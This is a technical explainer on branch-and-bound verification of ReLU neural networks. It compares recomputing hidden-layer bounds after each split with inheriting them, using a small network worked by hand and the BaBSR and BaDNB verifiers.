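# Recomputing hidden-layer bounds after ReLU splits in branch-and-bound verification of neural networks

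## How a verifier bounds a network and splits a ReLU

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input in some region. Many verifiers work on networks built from ReLUs (rectified linear units, which turn a number z into max(0, z)) and use branch and bound. The verifier computes a lower bound on the network's output. If that bound is too low to prove the requirement, the verifier splits the problem into two subproblems and bounds each one. These output bounds depend on bounds for the neurons inside the network, which each split can tighten. The verifier can recompute the inner bounds after every split, which takes time, or keep the old ones and process more subproblems in the same time.

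### The verification problem

The verifier usually has to prove that a network's single output f(x) is positive for every input x in a box. The box sets a lower and an upper limit on each number in x.

Robustness to small image changes fits this form. If each pixel of a correctly classified image may change by at most ε, the permitted images fill a box around the original. The classifier gives one score per class, and f(x) is the score of the correct class minus the score of some rival. If f is positive over the whole box, no permitted change makes that rival win, so proving robustness takes one proof per rival. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) brings other requirements to the same form by adding layers at the end of the network. A condition c·y > b on the original outputs y becomes a last layer with weights c and bias −b,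 and max-pooling layers, which output the largest of their inputs, combine several conditions with "and" or "or".

Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, called its pre-activation z, and passes z through its ReLU. The ReLU has two phases. It is active when z ≥ 0 and outputs z, and inactive when z ≤ 0 and outputs zero. As long as no ReLU changes phase, the whole network is a linear function, which is easy to minimise. But a network with N ReLUs can have up to 2^N phase combinations (*Learning to Split*, 2025). The verification problem is NP-complete (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, 2026), so every known exact method can take exponential time in the worst case.

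Verifiers therefore start by computing an output bound instead of the true minimum. This bound is a number that provably lies at or below f(x) for every x in the box. A positive bound proves the property, but a negative one is inconclusive, because f may fall below zero somewhere in the box or the bound may just be loose.

### From a ReLU to a triangle

The looseness comes from the ReLUs. To bound the output, a verifier first needs intermediate bounds, which are numbers l and u for each hidden neuron such that its pre-activation z provably satisfies l ≤ z ≤ u for every input in the box. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is active for all these inputs, and if u ≤ 0, it is inactive for all of them. In both cases its graph over [l, u] is a straight line, so the verifier can represent it exactly. A neuron with l < 0 < u is called unstable, because these bounds don't determine its phase (active or inactive).

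For an unstable neuron the verifier replaces the bent graph of the ReLU with a region that has straight edges. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, used three inequalities on the ReLU's output h:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The first two follow from the definition of the ReLU. The third is the line through (l, 0) and (u, u), the two ends of the graph. The three enclose the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which is the smallest convex region containing the graph over [l, u]. Every point of the triangle off the graph is error, a pair of values that the relaxed problem permits but the real ReLU cannot produce.

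The triangle has a base of length −l along the horizontal axis and a height of u, so its area is −l·u/2. The widest vertical gap between its top edge and the ReLU is −l·u/(u − l), at z = 0. Both the area and the gap grow with −l and with u. With l = −4 and u = 4, the area is 8 and the gap is 2. If the verifier proves a tighter lower bound of l = −1, the area falls to 2 and the gap to 0.8. If l reaches 0, the triangle collapses into a line and the neuron is no longer unstable.

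The width u − l alone is a poor guide to how much error a neuron's relaxation adds. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) compares a neuron with bounds [−2, 18] to one with bounds [−4, 4]. The first interval is two and a half times as wide, but the largest gap between its relaxation and the ReLU is 1.8, against 2 for the second. In the paper's example, the relaxed network gives a wrong result at a point where the first neuron has z = 8 and the second has z = 0. The gaps at that point are 1.0 and 2.0, so the neuron with the narrower interval contributes twice the error.

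### Interval propagation

Interval propagation takes the least computation of any method for obtaining intermediate bounds. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) describes it as enclosing each layer's values in a box. Suppose the verifier has an interval for each output of one layer. A neuron in the next layer has its smallest possible weighted sum when every output with a positive weight is at its lower bound and every output with a negative weight is at its upper bound. The opposite choice gives the largest sum. Applying the ReLU to both sums gives the interval to pass on. According to *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019), the computation takes only two forward passes through the network.

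Interval propagation has a weakness: it takes the worst case of each neuron separately, even if no single input produces those worst cases together. A toy network from Bunel and colleagues shows this. It has two inputs x₁ and x₂, each in [−2, 2], and two hidden neurons with pre-activations x₁ + x₂ and −x₁ − x₂. The output is −h₁ − h₂, and the task is to prove that it always exceeds −5. In the standard form, this means proving that f = 5 − h₁ − h₂ is always positive. Both pre-activations lie in [−4, 4], so both ReLU outputs lie in [0, 4], and interval propagation gives f ≥ 5 − 4 − 4 = −3, which is too low to prove the property. But the second pre-activation is always the negative of the first, so at most one ReLU output can be positive, and the true minimum of f is 1.

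### Linear bound propagation

Linear bound propagation tracks such dependencies. Its standard version is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. CROWN takes intermediate bounds for every hidden neuron and works backwards from the output.

1. Relax. Write f as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs and replace each output h with a straight line in its pre-activation z. Where the weight is positive, use a line below the ReLU. Where it is negative, use the line above, because a negative weight turns an upper limit on h into a lower limit on the product.
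2. Substitute. Each z is itself a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. Insert those sums and collect the terms, then relax that layer too, and continue until only the inputs remain. The result is f(x) ≥ a·x + c for every x in the box, with known coefficients a and a known constant c.
3. Minimise. A linear function over a box reaches its minimum at a corner: each input takes its lower limit if its coefficient is positive and its upper limit if it is negative. For a box with centre x₀ and half-width ε the answer is a·x₀ − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …) + c, and no solver is necessary.

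The line above the ReLU is the top edge of the triangle. The line below gives the bound h ≥ αz for some α between 0 and 1. Using one lower line instead of the triangle's two lower edges loosens the bound somewhat but keeps the expression a single linear function at every layer. CROWN sets α = 1 when u ≥ −l and α = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. With this choice of α, Zhang and colleagues certified perturbations 19 to 26 percent larger than Fast-Lin did on a four-layer network for handwritten digits and a seven-layer network for small colour photographs. Fast-Lin is an earlier method that gives both lines the same slope. Any α in the range yields a valid bound, so later verifiers tune it by gradient ascent.

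In the toy network both weights are negative, so both ReLUs are bounded by their upper lines, h₁ ≤ ½(x₁ + x₂) + 2 and h₂ ≤ −½(x₁ + x₂) + 2. The inputs cancel in the sum, so h₁ + h₂ ≤ 4 and f ≥ 1. One backward pass proves the property, and in this case the bound is exact.

### Two computations for every hidden neuron

The upper line of each unstable ReLU depends on both l and u, so the verifier needs both before it can bound the output. It computes them with the same procedure, treating the hidden neuron as the output of a shorter network. Minimising z gives l, and minimising −z and changing the sign gives u. The output needs only one computation, because proving f(x) > 0 requires only a lower bound.

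The verifier must also compute the bounds in order, from the first layer to the last. A pre-activation in the first hidden layer is a linear function of the input, so its two bounds over the box are exact. Each later layer's bounds depend on relaxations built from the bounds of all the layers before it, so errors accumulate with depth. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, explain that loose hidden bounds give the later layers too much freedom, so the relaxed network can take on values there that no actual input produces. Ehlers minimised and maximised every node with a linear program, rebuilt the relaxation from the tighter bounds, and pointed out that the verifier can repeat this cycle, since each tighter relaxation can yield tighter bounds again.

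Most of the computation therefore goes into the hidden layers. A seven-layer network with 1,024 neurons in each of its six hidden layers has 5,120 hidden neurons beyond the first layer. Bounding them takes 10,240 backward substitutions, two per neuron, while the output takes one. (Substitutions for the early layers are shorter, and a graphics processor runs many at once, but all of them must still be done.) Zhang and colleagues put CROWN's total computation on the order of m²n³ for a network of m layers with n neurons each. The second factor of m arises because every layer needs its own backward pass through all the layers before it. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) notes that intermediate bounds easily become the bottleneck. To limit this work, verifiers typically use a fast propagation method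 for the hidden neurons and save any slower method for the output.

### The branch-and-bound loop

If the output bound at the root, the original problem, is not positive, the verifier splits the problem by picking an unstable neuron and creating two children, one for each phase. The active child gets the split constraint z ≥ 0 and replaces the ReLU with h = z. The inactive child gets z ≤ 0 and h = 0. Both children eliminate that neuron's triangle and its error.

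The verifier then computes an output bound for each child. If the bound is positive, the verifier closes that subproblem, since no counterexample can lie there. If not, it returns the subproblem to the list of open ones and later splits another neuron in it. The verifier also tests concrete inputs. Li and colleagues, for instance, evaluate the real network at the corner of the box where the linear lower bound is smallest. If f is zero or negative there, the property is false and the search ends. If no counterexample is found, the search ends with a proof once no open subproblem remains.

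Bunel and colleagues divide such a verifier into a search strategy (which subproblem to solve next), a branching rule (what to split) and a bounding method. Intermediate bounds are part of the bounding method, though many branching rules also use them to score candidate neurons.

Splitting a ReLU fixes its phase, which alters the function that later layers receive and so can change the bounds of any neuron after the split one. The split also adds a constraint that removes inputs, which can narrow the range of a neuron anywhere in the network, including in earlier layers. Plain CROWN uses only the fixed phase. It still minimises over the entire box, including the removed inputs, so it cannot detect a child whose split constraints contradict each other. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Beta-CROWN* that branch and bound with plain CROWN is therefore incomplete unless a slower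 linear programming solver checks such cases. They instead use multipliers to include the split constraints in the propagation.

### Why inherited bounds stay valid

After a split, the verifier already has a full set of intermediate bounds from the parent. It can reuse these as inherited bounds, copying them into both children and changing only the split neuron's entry, with l set to 0 in the active child and u set to 0 in the inactive one. Alternatively, it can recompute the bounds for each child.

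A child can safely inherit its parent's bounds because its inputs are a subset of the parent's, namely those that also satisfy the new split constraint. If l ≤ z ≤ u holds for a hidden neuron at every input of the parent, it also holds at every input of the child and of any deeper descendant. At the split neuron, the constraint guarantees the new bound of zero. A relaxation built on these bounds still contains every value the real network can produce in the child, so the resulting output bound still lies at or below f there. Every input of the parent has z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0 at the split neuron, so the two children together cover the parent, and proving the property for both proves it for the parent. Elsaleh and colleagues rely on the parallel fact that, across separate verification runs, a combination of phases that is impossible for one query stays impossible for any query with smaller input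 and output regions.

Inherited bounds also don't prevent the search from finishing. Once splits have fixed the phase of every unstable neuron, no triangles remain and the relaxation no longer depends on l and u. A verifier that takes the split constraints into account then gets an exact answer. At worst, inherited bounds leave open a subproblem that tighter bounds would have closed, and the verifier needs further splits.

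Those further splits can be numerous, since each extra level of splitting doubles the number of subproblems at the bottom of the tree. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) gives limiting the tree's growth as its reason for tightening bounds after a split. Recomputed bounds can also move l or u past zero at an unsplit neuron. This fixes the neuron's phase, so the verifier never has to branch on it, and *Learning to Split* reports a significant saving from this. However, recomputing all the hidden bounds means calculating thousands of them in every subproblem. Bunel and colleagues found that updating only some of the layers is sometimes enough, and that the gain does not rise in proportion to the number of bounds updated.

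If recomputing bounds closes every branch one level earlier, it roughly halves the number of subproblems, so it saves time overall only if it less than doubles the time spent on each. Closing branches two levels earlier would justify spending nearly four times as long on each subproblem, and three levels earlier nearly eight times as long. Whether recomputing is worthwhile therefore depends on how many levels it saves on real networks and how quickly a verifier can do it.

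## A small network worked by hand: inherited and recomputed bounds compared

A network with two inputs and three hidden neurons is small enough to search completely by hand, and inherited and recomputed bounds already give it trees of different sizes. The inputs x₁ and x₂ each range over [−1, 1]. The first hidden layer has two neurons, with pre-activations

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂.

The second hidden layer has one neuron, and the output follows from it:

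p = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) − 1,  f = 1.2 − ReLU(p).

The verifier has to prove that f is positive on the whole box. A short case check confirms this and gives the exact minimum. If both first-layer ReLUs are active, p = 2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. If only one is active, p is either x₁ + x₂ − 1 or x₁ − x₂ − 1, again at most 1. If neither is active, p = −1. So p never exceeds 1, and the minimum of f is 0.2, attained at (1, 1) and (1, −1), among other points.

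### Bounds at the root

Both z₁ and z₂ range over exactly [−2, 2], so both neurons are unstable. The upper line of each ReLU runs from (−2, 0) to (2, 2), which gives ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1. Substituting both lines into p gives

p ≤ z₁/2 + z₂/2 + 1 = x₁ + 1 ≤ 2.

For the lower bound, this example always gives the lower line of an unstable ReLU the slope α = 0, which means using ReLU(z) ≥ 0. That yields p ≥ −1. (CROWN's own rule picks α = 1 when u = −l, as here, and would give only p ≥ 2x₁ − 1 ≥ −3. A verifier that also runs interval propagation gets −1 anyway.)

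So the root bounds place p in [−1, 2]. The lower end is exact, and the upper end is 1 too high. At the input (1, 1), for instance, z₂ is 0 and its ReLU outputs 0, but the upper line allows an output of 1.

The neuron p is unstable too. Its upper line runs from (−1, 0) to (2, 2), so ReLU(p) ≤ ⅔(p + 1), and the output bound is

f ≥ 1.2 − ⅔(p + 1) ≥ 1.2 − ⅔(x₁ + 2) ≥ −0.8.

That is a full unit below the true minimum, so the verifier has to split.

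Let m be the largest value of p that the relaxed first layer permits in a subproblem. The following formulas hold as long as p is unsplit and m is positive. If the verifier inherits the interval [−1, 2] for p, the output bound is 1.2 − ⅔(m + 1). If it recomputes the interval, the upper bound on p becomes m, so the new upper line meets the ReLU at p = m and the output bound is 1.2 − m. At the root, m is 2 and both formulas give −0.8.

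### The inactive child of z₁

Suppose the verifier splits on z₁ and takes the child with z₁ ≤ 0. In this child, ReLU(z₁) = 0, so p = ReLU(z₂) − 1. The upper line for z₂ then gives p ≤ z₂/2 ≤ 1, so m = 1.

With inherited bounds, the verifier still uses the line from (−1, 0) to (2, 2) for the neuron p. At p = 1 the line is at 4/3, while the ReLU outputs 1. This overestimate of 1/3 makes the output bound negative (1.2 − 4/3, or about −0.133), so the child stays open.

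However the verifier handles the split constraint z₁ ≤ 0, it cannot prove a lower bound above −0.133 for the relaxed output over the child. In terms of the inputs, the relaxed output is 1.2 − ⅔ − (x₁ − x₂)/3. Its minimum over the box is about −0.133, at x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1. At that point z₁ = 0, so the point satisfies the constraint and belongs to the child.

Recomputing p's interval does repair it. The new interval is [−1, 1], the upper line becomes ReLU(p) ≤ ½(p + 1), and

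f ≥ 1.2 − ½(1 + 1) = 0.2.

With recomputed bounds, the child closes, and its lower bound equals its true minimum. Both calculations set the output of z₁'s ReLU to zero, and an intermediate step in each shows that p cannot exceed 1. Only the recomputed version uses this limit to get a tighter linear bound on the ReLU of p.

### The active child, where a recomputed bound gets worse

In the child with z₁ ≥ 0 the verifier replaces ReLU(z₁) with z₁. Now

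p = z₁ + ReLU(z₂) − 1 ≤ z₁ + z₂/2 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ ≤ 2,

so m is still 2, and the output bound is −0.8 with inherited or recomputed bounds. The worst point is (1, 1), where z₁ = 2, so the constraint doesn't help here either.

The lower bound on p becomes looser. Since ReLU(z₂) ≥ 0, the verifier gets p ≥ z₁ − 1. If it ignores the split constraint and minimises z₁ over the whole box, it finds z₁ = −2 at (−1, −1) and concludes that p ≥ −3, which is weaker than the parent's bound of p ≥ −1.

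The new bound is valid but useless. At the root, the verifier bounded ReLU(z₁) from below by 0. In the child it uses z₁ instead, which is tighter where z₁ > 0 but looser where z₁ < 0. The split removed the inputs with z₁ < 0, but the verifier still includes them when it minimises over the whole box.

Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023) prove a result with this limit in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*. They use the same linear bounds to compute preimages, the sets of inputs for which a network's output meets some condition. They show that a ReLU split leaves the linear bounds up to the split layer unchanged, and that the later bounds are at least as tight as the parent's at every input inside the child. They prove nothing about inputs outside it. Even inside the child, the proof requires the neurons in earlier layers to be stable, because otherwise the split neuron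 isn't a linear function of the input and the verifier has to approximate the constraint as well. Tuning the slopes α by gradient ascent can also break the guarantee.

There are two ways to recover −1. The easier one is to intersect the new interval with the old one, keeping the larger lower bound and the smaller upper bound. Both intervals hold for every input in the child, so their intersection does too, and computing it takes one comparison per bound. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) includes this intersection in its update rule for layers before a split.

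The other way is to use the constraint. Since z₁ ≥ 0 in this child, subtracting βz₁ for some β ≥ 0 can only lower the expression z₁ − 1 there, so a minimum of (1 − β)z₁ − 1 over the whole box is a valid lower bound for p in the child. That minimum is

−1 − 2|1 − β|.

The bound equals −3 at β = 0, where the constraint has no influence, rises to −2 at β = ½ and −1 at β = 1, and then falls. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) proves in general that, for a linear function over a box with one linear constraint, the best β gives the exact constrained minimum. The bound is concave and piecewise linear in β, with bends only where some input's coefficient becomes zero, so a verifier can find the peak by checking the bends. Here both coefficients become zero at β = 1. Beta-CROWN uses multipliers of this kind for all split constraints at once.

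The lower bound of −3 on p does not loosen this child's own output bound, because the upper line for p passes through (2, 2) in either case. But it loosens output bounds further down the tree if the verifier stores it and the child's descendants inherit it. Suppose the next split gives z₂ ≤ 0, so that p = z₁ − 1 ≤ 1. With [−1, 2], the output bound is −0.133, as before. With [−3, 2], the upper line has a height of 1.6 at p = 1, and the output bound drops to −0.4.

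CROWN's choice of slope is another reason to intersect the inherited and recomputed bounds, even when no constraint is dropped. For a neuron with the interval [−2, 1], CROWN sets α = 0, so the lower line stays at 0. If a split narrows the interval to [−1, 1], CROWN switches to α = 1, and the lower line goes down to −1. A later neuron that adds this ReLU's output can then get a looser lower bound, even though the ReLU's input interval is tighter.

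### The two trees

The active child is still open, so the verifier splits it on z₂. If z₂ ≤ 0, then p = z₁ − 1 ≤ 1. If z₂ ≥ 0, then p = z₁ + z₂ − 1 = 2x₁ − 1 ≤ 1. In both cases m = 1. The bounds for all the subproblems so far are:

| Subproblem | Largest permitted p | Output bound, inherited | Output bound, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 2 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| z₁ ≤ 0 | 1 | −0.133 | 0.2 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 | 2 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
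| z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≤ 0 | 1 | −0.133 | 0.2 |
| z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≥ 0 | 1 | −0.133 | 0.2 |

The search with recomputation ends after these five subproblems, while the search with inheritance still has three open leaves. In two of them, both first-layer neurons are already exact, so all the remaining error comes from the outdated line for p, and only a split on p can remove it. The same split finishes the third leaf, z₁ ≤ 0. The child with p ≤ 0 has f = 1.2, and the child with p ≥ 0 has f = 1.2 − p, which is at least 0.2 because p is at most 1. Both children therefore close, but splitting all three leaves adds six subproblems, for a total of 11.

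The verifier needs fewer subproblems if, after splitting on z₁, it splits both children on p instead of z₂. This closes the inactive side of z₁. On the active side, the part with p ≤ 0 closes, but the part with p ≥ 0 keeps its bound of −0.8 because the relaxed network still allows p = 2. Splitting that part on z₂ closes it, for a total of nine subproblems including the root.

Splitting on p at the root is better still. The child with p ≤ 0 closes immediately. The other child needs a split on z₁, whose inactive side closes, and then a split on z₂ on the active side. The tree has seven subproblems, the minimum for inherited bounds. In a tree of five, one child of the root would have to close immediately and the other after one more split. No root split allows this, because starting with z₁ or z₂ leaves both children open, and starting with p leaves one child that needs two more levels of splits.

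The seven-node order is a poor choice for a verifier that recomputes. No hidden neurons come after p, so making p exact leaves no later interval to tighten, and the search takes seven subproblems whether it inherits or recomputes bounds. The best neuron to split first is therefore z₁ (or z₂, by symmetry) if the verifier recomputes its intermediate bounds, and p if it doesn't.

Recomputing bounds produces fewer subproblems in this network, but not necessarily less work. The intervals for z₁ and z₂ come straight from the weights, so the root needs two backward substitutions for p and one for f. With inheritance, every later subproblem needs one more, which makes 9 for the seven-node tree and 11 for the nine-node tree. Recomputing both ends of p's interval everywhere takes three substitutions for each of the five subproblems, or 15 in total. Because the lower end is already exact at the root,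 a verifier that recomputes only the upper end afterward needs 11. The substitutions for p are slightly shorter than those for f, but inheritance with the right splitting order still takes less work at this size. Recomputation can save a lot only when there are many more levels of the tree for it to remove.

### What a split changes

The example contains three separate effects of a split, and verifiers differ in which of them they use.

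Splitting makes the neuron's own relaxation exact, removing the triangle for z₁, which had an area of 2 and a largest gap of 1. Inherited bounds keep this whole improvement because it requires no recomputation. It raises the inactive child's bound from −0.8 to −0.133. It does not improve the active child's bound, because the upper line for z₁ was already exact at the worst point, (1, 1).

The fixed phase can also tighten bounds in later layers, and here it lowers the upper bound on p from 2 to 1. De Palma and colleagues note that a split in layer k can affect every hidden layer from k + 1 onwards. Recomputing after a split in an early layer can therefore tighten bounds in the most layers, but it also takes the most computation.

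The split constraint removes inputs, so it can tighten the bounds of neurons that the fixed phase cannot affect, in the same layer as the split neuron or in earlier layers. *Learning to Split* gives an example in which the constraint determines the phase of another neuron in the same layer. The inputs are x₁ in [−1, 1] and x₂ in [0, 1], and the two neurons have pre-activations a = 2x₁ and b = x₁ − x₂. At the root, b lies in [−2, 1]. If the verifier fixes a ≤ 0, then x₁ ≤ 0, and since x₂ is never negative, b ≤ 0. The phase of b is therefore an implied phase, which plain CROWN would not detect.

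*Learning to Split* uses the example to argue that the order of splits matters, and says that splitting on b first leaves the phase of a undetermined in both children. That is right for b ≤ 0 but not for b ≥ 0, where x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ 0, so a ≥ 0 and its ReLU must be active. Splitting on either neuron first therefore fixes the other's phase in one child. The order does matter for the property in that paper, which asks whether the output ReLU(b) − ReLU(a) can be −0.5 or less, because the branch a ≤ 0 has an output of exactly zero and needs no further splitting.

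A constraint doesn't always tighten the bounds on neighbouring neurons. It can raise a neuron's lower bound only if it removes every point of the box where the linear expression for that bound is smallest, and it can reduce an upper bound only if it removes every point where the expression for that bound is largest. Wang and colleagues illustrate the weakness of plain propagation with the sum x + y, bounded in [−2, 2], and the ignored constraint x − y ≥ 0. In this section, x + y is z₁ and x − y is z₂. But both extremes of x + y, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), satisfy the constraint, so applying it leaves the interval at [−2, 2]. In the worked network, splitting on z₁ likewise leaves the interval for z₂ unchanged. The constraint's only effect in the five-node tree is to bring the lower bound on p back to −1, which intersection also does.

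Recomputation can tighten bounds more when the split is in a later layer. If p ≤ 0, the two first-layer ReLU outputs add up to at most 1, so the upper bounds on z₁ and z₂ both fall from 2 to 1. That child closes even without the tighter bounds, so a more useful case is the subproblem with p ≥ 0 and z₁ ≥ 0, which the seven-node tree left open at −0.8. The calculation has three steps.

1. The upper line for z₂ gives p ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂. Since p ≥ 0, every input in this subproblem satisfies 3x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.
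2. Under that condition the smallest value of z₂ = x₁ − x₂ is −4/3, at x₁ = −1/3 and x₂ = 1. The interval for z₂ shrinks from [−2, 2] to [−4/3, 2], although z₂ is in an earlier layer than p.
3. The upper line for z₂ now starts at (−4/3, 0), which gives ReLU(z₂) ≤ 0.6z₂ + 0.8. Substituting it gives p ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.4x₂ − 0.2 ≤ 1.8, and the output bound rises from −0.8 to −0.6.

The tighter line for z₂ gives a stricter condition on the inputs, so the verifier can repeat the recomputation. The next round raises the lower bound of z₂ to −9/8 and the output bound to −0.52. Further rounds move the output bound toward −7/15, about −0.467, but never past it, so the subproblem still needs its split on z₂ and these rounds would have been wasted. Practical methods for earlier layers, such as the one in PREMAP2, use a version of the step that takes less computation instead of repeating it until the bounds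 converge.

Bunel and colleagues describe a thorough way to capture all three effects. After a split, the verifier adds the split's constraint to the linear program for each hidden neuron and solves for the neuron's new minimum and maximum.

### Splitting the input box instead

A verifier can also split the input box by halving the range of one input. Each child is also a box, so the verifier runs the same propagation on a smaller domain without an extra constraint. The smaller domain applies directly to every neuron in the network. Bunel and colleagues consider this an advantage over ReLU splits, which may not tighten the bounds in layers before the split neuron. They also point out that input splits can't contradict one another, whereas a set of ReLU splits may describe a region that contains no inputs.

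Halving the range of x₁ in the worked network raises the lower bound on f above the root's −0.8 in both children, whereas the ReLU split on z₁ left its active child at −0.8. For x₁ in [−1, 0], the intervals for z₁ and z₂ both shrink to [−2, 1], the upper bound on p falls to 1/3, and f ≥ 0.867, so this child closes. For x₁ in [0, 1], both intervals become [−1, 2], the upper bound on p is 5/3, and f ≥ −0.467.

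However, all three neurons are still unstable in the open half, so the input split has made every triangle smaller but eliminated none. If the verifier halves x₁ again, the piece with x₁ in [½, 1] has an output bound of −0.2. If it halves x₂ instead, both pieces have a bound of −0.3. Five subproblems are therefore not enough for input splitting, although they were enough for ReLU splitting with recomputation. With three hidden neurons, a ReLU search can't need more than 15 subproblems, even if it splits on every neuron in every branch. The number of halvings has no such limit, and it grows as the true minimum of f gets closer to zero.

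The bigger problem is the number of inputs. Zhang and colleagues note in their preimage work that halving a box once along each of its d dimensions produces 2^d pieces. They split inputs for control tasks with two to eight inputs, and ReLUs for images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels. Bunel and colleagues likewise found input splits very effective on small problems with few inputs but often inadequate for large networks. One exception, with a different kind of input set, is *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026), which verifies images in which an attacker may change only a few pixels and splits on which pixels those are.

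## BaBSR and BaDNB: recomputing at every split against bounding once at the root

BaBSR, the verifier that Bunel and colleagues built for image networks with thousands of ReLUs, recomputes hidden-layer bounds after every split. Its successor BaDNB, by De Palma and colleagues, computes them once at the root, and every subproblem inherits them. The policy changed because the output bound became much faster to compute. BaBSR solves a linear program for it, which takes so long that recomputing the hidden-layer bounds adds little to the total time. BaDNB computes it on a graphics processor (GPU) in milliseconds, so recomputing the hidden-layer bounds would take up a large part of the total. De Palma and colleagues tested both policies in the same verifier, and inheriting the bounds was faster on all three of their networks.

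### How BaBSR handles a split

BaBSR (branch and bound with "smart ReLU" branching) always works on the open subproblem with the lowest output bound.

1. It gives every unstable neuron a score, which estimates how much a split there would raise the output bound, and splits the neuron with the highest score. One backward pass yields all the scores, because the estimate leaves the intermediate bounds as they were before the split.
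2. In each child it sets l or u of the split neuron to zero. It then bounds the neurons in later layers by two methods, interval propagation and the method of Wong and Kolter, and keeps the better result.
3. It passes the triangle relaxation and the split constraints to Gurobi, a commercial solver, which minimises the output as a linear program.
4. It runs the real network on the input that the linear program found, in case that input is a counterexample.

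Wong and Kolter's method is a form of linear bound propagation that bounds each unstable ReLU above and below by parallel lines of slope u/(u − l). It doesn't always give tighter bounds than interval propagation, so BaBSR runs both. At the root of the network worked by hand above, interval propagation places the second-layer neuron p in [−1, 3], and Wong and Kolter's method places it in [−2, 2]. The worked example uses their intersection, [−1, 2].

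Interval propagation also restores the lower bound that got worse in the active child, where z₁ ≥ 0. Wong and Kolter's method minimises 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 1 over the whole box and gets −3. Interval propagation starts from the updated range [0, 2] for z₁ and gets −1 again. BaBSR would therefore finish that network in five subproblems if it split on z₁ first and z₂ second.

Bunel and colleagues chose these two methods for their speed. They also built a more thorough version, reluBaB, which solves linear programs for the hidden neurons as well. On a small aircraft collision-avoidance network with six layers of 50 neurons, reluBaB solved far more properties than Ehlers's verifier, Planet, which uses the same relaxation but doesn't rebuild it after each split. It did so despite taking 1.69 seconds per subproblem, more than a thousand times as long as Planet's 1.5 milliseconds or so. The programs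 also differ in language and linear programming solver, so the bounds don't account for all of that difference. On networks for handwritten digits, reluBaB solved no properties within 100 seconds.

### How many bounds a split affects

A split in hidden layer k can alter the bounds of every later layer, at two computations per neuron. If layer j has n_j neurons and the last hidden layer is number n − 1, recomputing everything for one child takes

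2n_{k+1} + 2n_{k+2} + … + 2n_{n−1}

computations. The sum is largest when k = 1, which gives the worst case that De Palma and colleagues state, the sum of 2n_k for k from 2 to n − 1. The first hidden layer never enters the count, because its bounds over the box are already exact.

De Palma and colleagues tested on three convolutional networks that classify small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. Their layer sizes give these counts:

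| Network | Neurons in each hidden layer | Bounds to recompute after a split in layer 1, 2, 3, … |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 2,048; 1,024; 100 | 2,248; 200; 0 |
| Wide | 4,096; 2,048; 100 | 4,296; 200; 0 |
| Deep | 2,048; 2,048; 2,048; 512; 100 | 9,416; 5,320; 1,224; 200; 0 |

So the same policy can take thousands of computations for one split and none for another. A split in the last hidden layer, as with p in the worked network, leaves no hidden-layer bounds to recompute.

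The formula also explains why reluBaB fails on handwritten digits. The smaller of the two digit networks has hidden layers of 784, 392 and 50 neurons, and reluBaB always splits in the earliest layer that still has an unstable neuron. A first-layer split requires 2 × (392 + 50) = 884 linear programs. Bunel and colleagues report 0.17 seconds for one linear program on this network, so a single subproblem would take about 150 seconds. The programs for hidden neurons are smaller than the one for the output, but even if they took half as long, a single subproblem would take most of the 100 seconds.

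For convolutional layers, the formula overstates how many bounds can change. A first-layer neuron in Base feeds at most four positions in each of the second layer's 16 channels, so fixing its phase directly affects at most 64 of the 1,024 neurons there. Including the 100 neurons of the last hidden layer, propagation could tighten at most 328 bounds, out of the 2,248 in the worst case.

### The linear program and its replacement

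BaBSR takes more than two seconds to solve one linear program on the larger digit network, which has 4,804 hidden neurons. Bunel and colleagues say these programs are the main obstacle to verifying bigger networks. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) add that linear programming solvers cannot use the massive parallelism of GPUs. In their tests on a Deep network with the same design, BaBSR averaged 365 subproblems in 2,855 seconds, or nearly eight seconds each. Their verifier, which bounds the output by linear bound propagation on a GPU and tunes the slopes of the lower bounding lines, averaged 1,439 subproblems in 82 seconds, or about 57 milliseconds each.

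De Palma and colleagues kept BaBSR's triangle relaxation but wrote a solver for it that suits a GPU. The solver makes two copies of each layer's pre-activations. One copy, z_A, is the result of the weighted sums, and the other, z_B, is what enters the ReLUs. Instead of requiring the copies to be equal, the solver adds a charge for any difference and minimises

f + Σ ρ_k · (z_B,k − z_A,k)

over the relaxed network, for a chosen set of multipliers ρ_k. At every point where the copies agree the extra terms vanish, so the minimum can't lie above that of the linear program, and it is a valid output bound for any ρ.

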